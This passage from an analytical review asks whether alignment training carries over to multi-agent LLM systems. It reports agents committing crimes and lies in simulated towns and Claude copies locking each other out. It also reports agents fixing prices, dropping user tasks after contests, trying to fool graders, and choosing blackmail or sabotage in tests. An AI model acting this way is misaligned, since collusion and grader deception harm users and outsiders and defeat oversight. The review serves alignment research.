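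These figures come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" and found the same broad pattern, but they do not say how many times, and they make no statistical claims about the models. For the mixed town, the paper's counts for each agent add up to 237 crimes, but *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's shorter account of the same study, gives a total of 352.

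In that account, the company writes that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. The paper's figures give this claim little support. The two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. The crimes the researchers counted did not include intimidation. None of the 12 confirmed lies in the mixed town came from a Claude agent, so by that measure Claude behaved no worse there than among other Claude agents.

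The Grok agents changed far more, and for the better. In their own town, 4.6% of their actions were crimes. At that rate, the three Grok agents in the mixed town would have committed about 105 crimes, but they committed ten. Akkil and colleagues suggest that their more law-abiding neighbours restrained them. But the Grok town collapsed in four days, so the shortage of resources there may explain much of the difference.

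In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil says that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others in the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. To show that mixing models causes such changes in behaviour, the researchers would need to run many towns and vary only the agents' neighbours.

The agents were not very good at forming corrupt alliances. In the Grok town, they made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all the towns, the researchers could confirm no completed bribes and only two completed vote trades, one of which the recipient publicly rejected and refunded. As with the "collusion on paper" in Colosseum, counting offers would greatly exaggerate the number of working coalitions.

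The company has a commercial interest in how people read these results. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a basic part of autonomous systems. Such safeguards may well be useful, but the study did not compare towns with and without them.

### Copies of Claude in conflict

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind the peaceful town, behaved very differently in a test where agents had conflicting goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives results by model for the conflict that Anderson describes. In this test, three copies of one model were converting a program to different languages. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a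 truce.

A group of copies can therefore be peaceful in one setting and destructive in another, without any bad influence from other models. A newer model can do much better in the same conflict, but the test doesn't show whether alignment training or greater skill made the difference. Anthropic found that its more capable models often locked the others out before making peace.

Agents that are good at making peace may also be good at colluding. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents ended a pointless fight by holding a contest to decide which language was fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set them. In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents compete on price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

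Anthropic concludes that good coordination does not follow from intelligence or from the alignment of individual agents. However, the pricing agents had instructions that favoured collusion, and the researchers did not compare versions of a model with more and less alignment training.

### How far training carries over for a single model

Research on single models shows alignment training can change behaviour in situations very unlike the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional opportunities to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took these opportunities 22% of the time on average. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model resisted temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training responses also included thoughtful reasoning about ethics, the rate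 fell to about 3%.

Training on a quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude only gave advice, cut misbehaviour to about 1%. It took a twenty-eighth of the text that the temptation scenarios needed for the same result. The model also did better on a broader automated audit. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude revised its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than how closely the examples resembled the test.

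Other studies have had mixed results. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on documents about its intended values can change what it learns from later alignment training. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of similar documents tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and did not carry over to realistic tests with chats and agents. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. This improved one open model on a range of other tests, but had a much weaker effect on two others.

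Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' success is compatible with this, since their first attempt also transferred badly and they had to try many kinds of training data.

Training for one purpose can also spread other traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Its framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If every copy of a model in a group seeks reward, each could have a reason to help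 the others fool a grader, as OpenAI's agents tried to do on their message board.

The evidence that training produces reward-seekers is also mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader, and less with users or developers, as training went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

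All of this work tests models one at a time. For the benefits to carry over to groups, a model would have to apply its values to messages from other agents as well as to requests from people, and keep applying them after seeing others gain from breaking the rules. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think the lack of tool use was largely responsible for its misbehaviour as an agent. Training that leaves out groups could cause similar problems. But the training on advice worked without any examples of the model acting as an agent, so training may not need to cover every situation directly.

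An agent's name might affect how much it misbehaves. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model then partly stops acting as the character that its safety training shaped. Agents in groups usually have other names, such as Alice or prover-theta.

### When one failure is enough

Good results with single agents may protect a group less than they seem to. Suppose each of n agents independently breaks a rule with probability q. The chance that at least one of them does so is

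1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Cutting each agent's chance of misbehaving from 22% to 1%, the rates in Kutasov and colleagues' study, lowers the chance that at least one of ten agents misbehaves from 92% to 10%. With a hundred agents, the chance is still 63% at the lower rate. In the DeepMind swarm, a single agent's trick gave the others something to copy, so how the remaining agents respond to a bad example also matters in a large swarm.

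Training could do much more against collusion that needs two willing partners. If each partner independently accepts with probability q, both accept with probability q². The same training would reduce the probability that both accept from about 4.8% to 0.01%.

But copies of one model may not decide independently. The four smallest models in Zeng and Rudzicz's study accepted all 4,000 of the unfair offers they received. If each copy accepts with probability q and two copies always make the same decision, the chance that both accept is q instead of q², so requiring both to agree adds no protection. A partner with different training can restore some of that protection, as Claude did when it turned down GPT-4.1.

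### Training agents together

A developer could also include other agents in the training. Anthropic calls for environments that put agents under social pressure, much as evolution did with people, and for institutions designed for agents. Chica and colleagues' experiment, in which a penalty for high prices nearly ended collusion, is a simple example of joint training. But their agents could only choose prices, and the penalty covered exactly the behaviour the researchers wanted to prevent. Language models can collude in many more ways, so penalising one form of collusion might lead to another.

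If agents share a reward based on a grader's score, they all gain from deceiving the grader, and training could make them better at it. Rewarding smooth cooperation carries a similar risk, since it may have led to OpenAI's message board. The reward would have to penalize harm to outsiders, and some training partners should propose collusion so that agents practice refusing and reporting it.

Training should also vary the language models' partners. Otherwise the models might learn to behave well only with familiar partners, much as some Q-learning agents collude only with familiar ones. A fair test would therefore use unfamiliar partners and a new kind of incentive to misbehave.

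Training agents not to collude would also require good benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery, that public tests already measure. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on larger models. A similar search for methods against collusion would need a test that distinguishes collusion from useful teamwork. Without one, the search might produce agents that refuse to cooperate at all.

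### No effect, no transfer or no test

Alignment training probably has some effect on how models behave in groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down every partner that invited it into an openly unfair alliance, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiment even after seeing a cheat accepted. Alignment training is a plausible cause of both results, although models from different developers also differ in other ways.

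A more moderate claim is that alignment training improves how a model behaves alone but doesn't carry over to groups. The best evidence for this would be models that behave well alone and badly with others, and there are such cases, but they often have another explanation. GPT-5.6-Luna cheated more in Vaid's teams mainly because of one sentence in their instructions. The evidence that Claude agents picked up bad habits in the mixed town is three crimes by one agent.

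A model can behave clearly worse in a group than alone even if its alignment training carried over to groups. Suppose a trained model breaks a rule 2% of the time alone and 10% of the time in a group. If the rates before training were 20% alone and 60% in a group, training greatly reduced rule-breaking in both settings. If they were 20% and 10%, training helped only when the model was alone. The trained model's results are the same in both cases, so researchers need to test the untrained version as well to distinguish them.

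None of the group experiments described here included that comparison, so they don't measure the size of the effect. Outside researchers could make it using open models, such as those that Samyani and Jozdien trained.
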